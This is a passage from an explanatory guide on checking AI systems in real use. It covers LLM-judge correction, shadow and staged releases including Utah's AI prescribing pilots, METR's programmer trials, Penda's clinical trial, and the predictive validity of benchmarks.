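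The correction is valid only if the 300 conversations are a random sample of the same traffic as the 10,000. If the engineers labelled conversations that customers had complained about, they might find 60 false passes instead of 20. The corrected rate would then be about 69%, and they couldn't tell from the formula that it was wrong. Labels from March also can't correct June's scores if the judge, the assistant or the mix of messages has changed.

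Human labels matter most when the lab score and the judge's pass rate on real conversations seem to agree. The shop's reweighted lab score was 88.5%, and the judge passes 88% of real conversations. If the same judge scored both, both figures are probably too high. The corrected rate is 6.5 points below the reweighted lab score, with a margin of ±3.9 points. Without human labels, the engineers would conclude that their test had predicted real use almost perfectly.

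### Running the new version unseen

Logs show only how the current assistant performs. To check a new version, the shop can send every incoming message to both versions and show customers only the current version's reply. Unlike a replay of old conversations, this uses live order data and includes any delays in the live database. The engineers have to block the new version from using tools that change anything, or a customer could be refunded twice. They also learn only how the new version would reply to each message, not how a whole conversation with it would go, because the customer is responding to the current version.

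This check measures agreement with the existing process, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, said before the service began that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). If so, the AI would rarely change what patients get. The figure doesn't show whether the doctors' plans were good or how dangerous the other 1% were. The shop should therefore have people read the cases in which its two versions disagree, without telling them which version wrote which reply.

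### Staged release: acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of review by doctors. Patients upload photos of their face and give their medical history, and the AI can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Severe or complex cases go to a human doctor, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

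For the first 100 patients, doctors review each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the next stage, the AI issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that this stage covers about 500 more patients, while Sunil says it covers the first 500 prescriptions. After that, doctors check only a sample.

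If doctors find no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the company can rule out a rate above 3%. After 600 cases without one, it can rule out a rate above 0.5%. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". The pilot is more useful than he suggests, because live patients may take worse photos or describe their history less carefully. Ten thousand tests without a serious mistake would put a much lower limit on the failure rate, but only for cases like those in the test.

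The review has weaknesses too. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may agree with it more readily than one who decides independently. Acne also gets better and worse by itself, and the reported design has no comparison group, so the weekly check-ins can reveal patients who aren't improving but can't show that the AI treats acne as well as a doctor would. Nolla must send the state monthly reports. The state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), grants relief from certain rules for 12 months and states that the relief is not an endorsement.

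Doctronic's pilot has a similar design. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. At that rate, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would appear in the sample about once in 10,000 renewals. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in its first stage, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with doctors above "minor-to-moderate" medical risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

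The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. One of its concerns was that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Reviewing renewals one at a time could easily miss this harm, because each may look reasonable on its own.

The shop could begin by giving the new version to 5% of its customers and having an employee approve each refund. If software picks the 5% at random and the shop records the same outcomes for everyone else, this stage is already a small randomised trial.

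### When METR timed programmers

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a system makes a difference, because chance alone decides who gets it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR of 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

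Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had suggested the opposite. In one, programmers built a very simple web server 56% faster with AI. That task needed no knowledge of an existing project, and the programmers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass. Other studies of real work found 14% to 51% more output with AI, but they used measures such as lines of code, which AI can increase by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before assigning it.

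Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown applies to 16 experts working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is a more general warning. If the shop asked its staff whether a tool saved them time, it could be wrong even about whether the tool sped them up or slowed them down.

In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

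METR doesn't trust these numbers. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and lower pay probably put off more of them. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gets a speedup of 20% with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, compared with about 6% overall.

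The shop can avoid most of this problem by having software assign customers to the old or new version. The shop should count each customer's result in the assigned group, even if the customer gives up and phones instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 82% of problems solved, it needs about 6,000 conversations in each group. At 20,000 conversations a month, that takes less than three weeks.

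### Fewer clinical errors, but no clear gain for patients

Language models often outperform doctors on written cases, and Penda's later studies show that these lab gains carry over at least partly to real work. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the redesigned AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed visit records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

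In the Oxford trial, by contrast, members of the public who used capable chatbots did no better than people without them. Penda's users were trained, and the tool read their notes automatically, so nobody had to know what to ask. The tool's benefits also grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose model the tool used, but the doctors who rated the errors were independent. GPT-4.1's ratings gave larger reductions, of 19% and 22%, so an uncorrected LLM judge would have overstated the benefit.

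The next question was whether patients recovered more often. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at Penda's clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted how many patients' treatment failed within 14 days:

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
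|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the tool, so 1 means no difference. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the odds of failure were lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. The interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients with the tool.

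Better treatment plans may have had little effect on recovery because so few treatments failed. Clinicians also didn't always follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

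The lab gains therefore carried over to the field if field performance means sound treatment plans, but nobody knows yet whether they also helped patients recover. The shop likewise has to decide whether to judge field performance by whether reviewers accept the replies or by whether customers need to write again.

### Choosing tests by how well they predict

Once the shop has checked several releases in real use, it can see which of its tests predict performance there. Exam designers call this predictive validity, meaning how well a test's scores forecast a later or outside result, such as job performance. They usually measure it with a correlation.

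Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking AI agents by predictive validity instead of by average score. They work with a benchmark in which agents help to maintain industrial equipment, and they suggest three checks of whether a ranking holds:

- on tasks that the testers held back at random
- on a type of equipment that the ranking didn't include
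- on the same tasks with different wording, renamed machines or irrelevant details

They then combine an agent's results into one number:

score = α × average result − β × variation in its rank across the checks − γ × variation in its results across tasks.

The weights α, β and γ are not yet settled. Despite its name, the formula also doesn't quite measure predictive validity, which is a correlation across many agents and therefore a property of a test rather than of a single agent. The formula instead gives higher scores to agents whose results stay steady, so an agent that ranked higher on the reworded tasks than on the originals would lose points for it.

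The main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams. In the planning contest, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams, and scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. Those 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so ties made some changes in rank inevitable. In the execution contest, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams it could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

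The paper has better evidence that a single score is a poor forecast of performance in real use. On a related benchmark, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests were as vague as those equipment operators make. The pass rate also differed between bearings (84.1%) and motors (42.7%).

Patel and colleagues admit that they haven't tested their proposal at scale, that all their evidence comes from one industry, and that they have no data linking their rankings to results in real use, such as how often operators overrule an agent. Their three checks are useful, but they only compare one part of a benchmark with another. The shop has field results, so it can compare the tests with real use directly. For each release, it can record the score on every test and the corrected pass rate from the logs, then keep the tests whose scores rank the releases in the same order as the pass rates.

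This check needs several releases, because a useless test has a one in six chance of ordering three correctly. If the shop tried 20 useless tests, about three would look perfect. With five releases, the chance falls to one in 120. The releases' field results also have to differ by more than the margin of error, or there is no reliable order to predict.

### Late, confounded and out-of-date results

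Results from field studies often arrive too late. Penda's trial ended enrolment in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. The trial used GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results depend on that version. METR's 19% slowdown was probably out of date by 2026.

Some field checks are quick, such as labelling 300 conversations, which takes 25 hours. Old trials can remain useful for what they show about people, such as how the programmers misjudged their own speed or how the clinicians tended to ignore good advice. The size of an effect goes out of date much faster, so the shop should repeat its own check with every major release.

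Field results can also be confounded, meaning that something else changed at the same time as the system. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate is 80.7% overall, as in the earlier example, with 88% for order status and 45% for disputes. Just before the holidays, the shop releases a new version that is equally good. If disputes rise from 10% to 20% of messages and order status falls from 60% to 50%, the overall rate drops to 76.4%, making the new version look 4.3 points worse.

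A simple remedy is to keep the old version running for a random 5% of customers, who face the same holiday rush. At 20,000 conversations a month, the old version would handle about 1,000 and the new one about 19,000. If people labelled them all, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions would be about ±2.5 points. Labelling fewer conversations would widen that margin.

### What to state beside a lab score

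The official documents from NIST and NAAIMES mentioned at the start give evaluators little to copy here. Patel and colleagues want every entry on a leaderboard to state the agent's architecture, reasoning mode, method of retrieval, prompt constraints and type of scorer. They also ask for the variation between runs, the hardware and the full records. These details help other evaluators to understand or repeat a test, but a manager who has to act on the score also needs to know what it covers. The shop could put this beside its 80%:

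| What to state | The shop's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | how often the assistant handles written messages acceptably |
| Test cases | 600, written by the shop's engineers, with a language model playing the customer |
| System | the exact version, including its model, instructions and tools |
| Result | 80% as tested; 88.5% when weighted by real traffic, ±2.4 points for sampling error |
| Scorer | LLM judge, about 6 points too generous on 300 real conversations |
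| Field check | corrected pass rate of 82% (±3.1 points) on 10,000 real conversations |
| Not covered | customers who phone, product recalls, mistakes rarer than about one in 200 |
| Valid until | the next change to the model, the instructions or the returns policy |

The entry for the field check should list the dates of the conversations and who labelled them. A team that hasn't done a field check should write "none", so that readers don't mistake the margin of error on the lab score for the likely error in real use.
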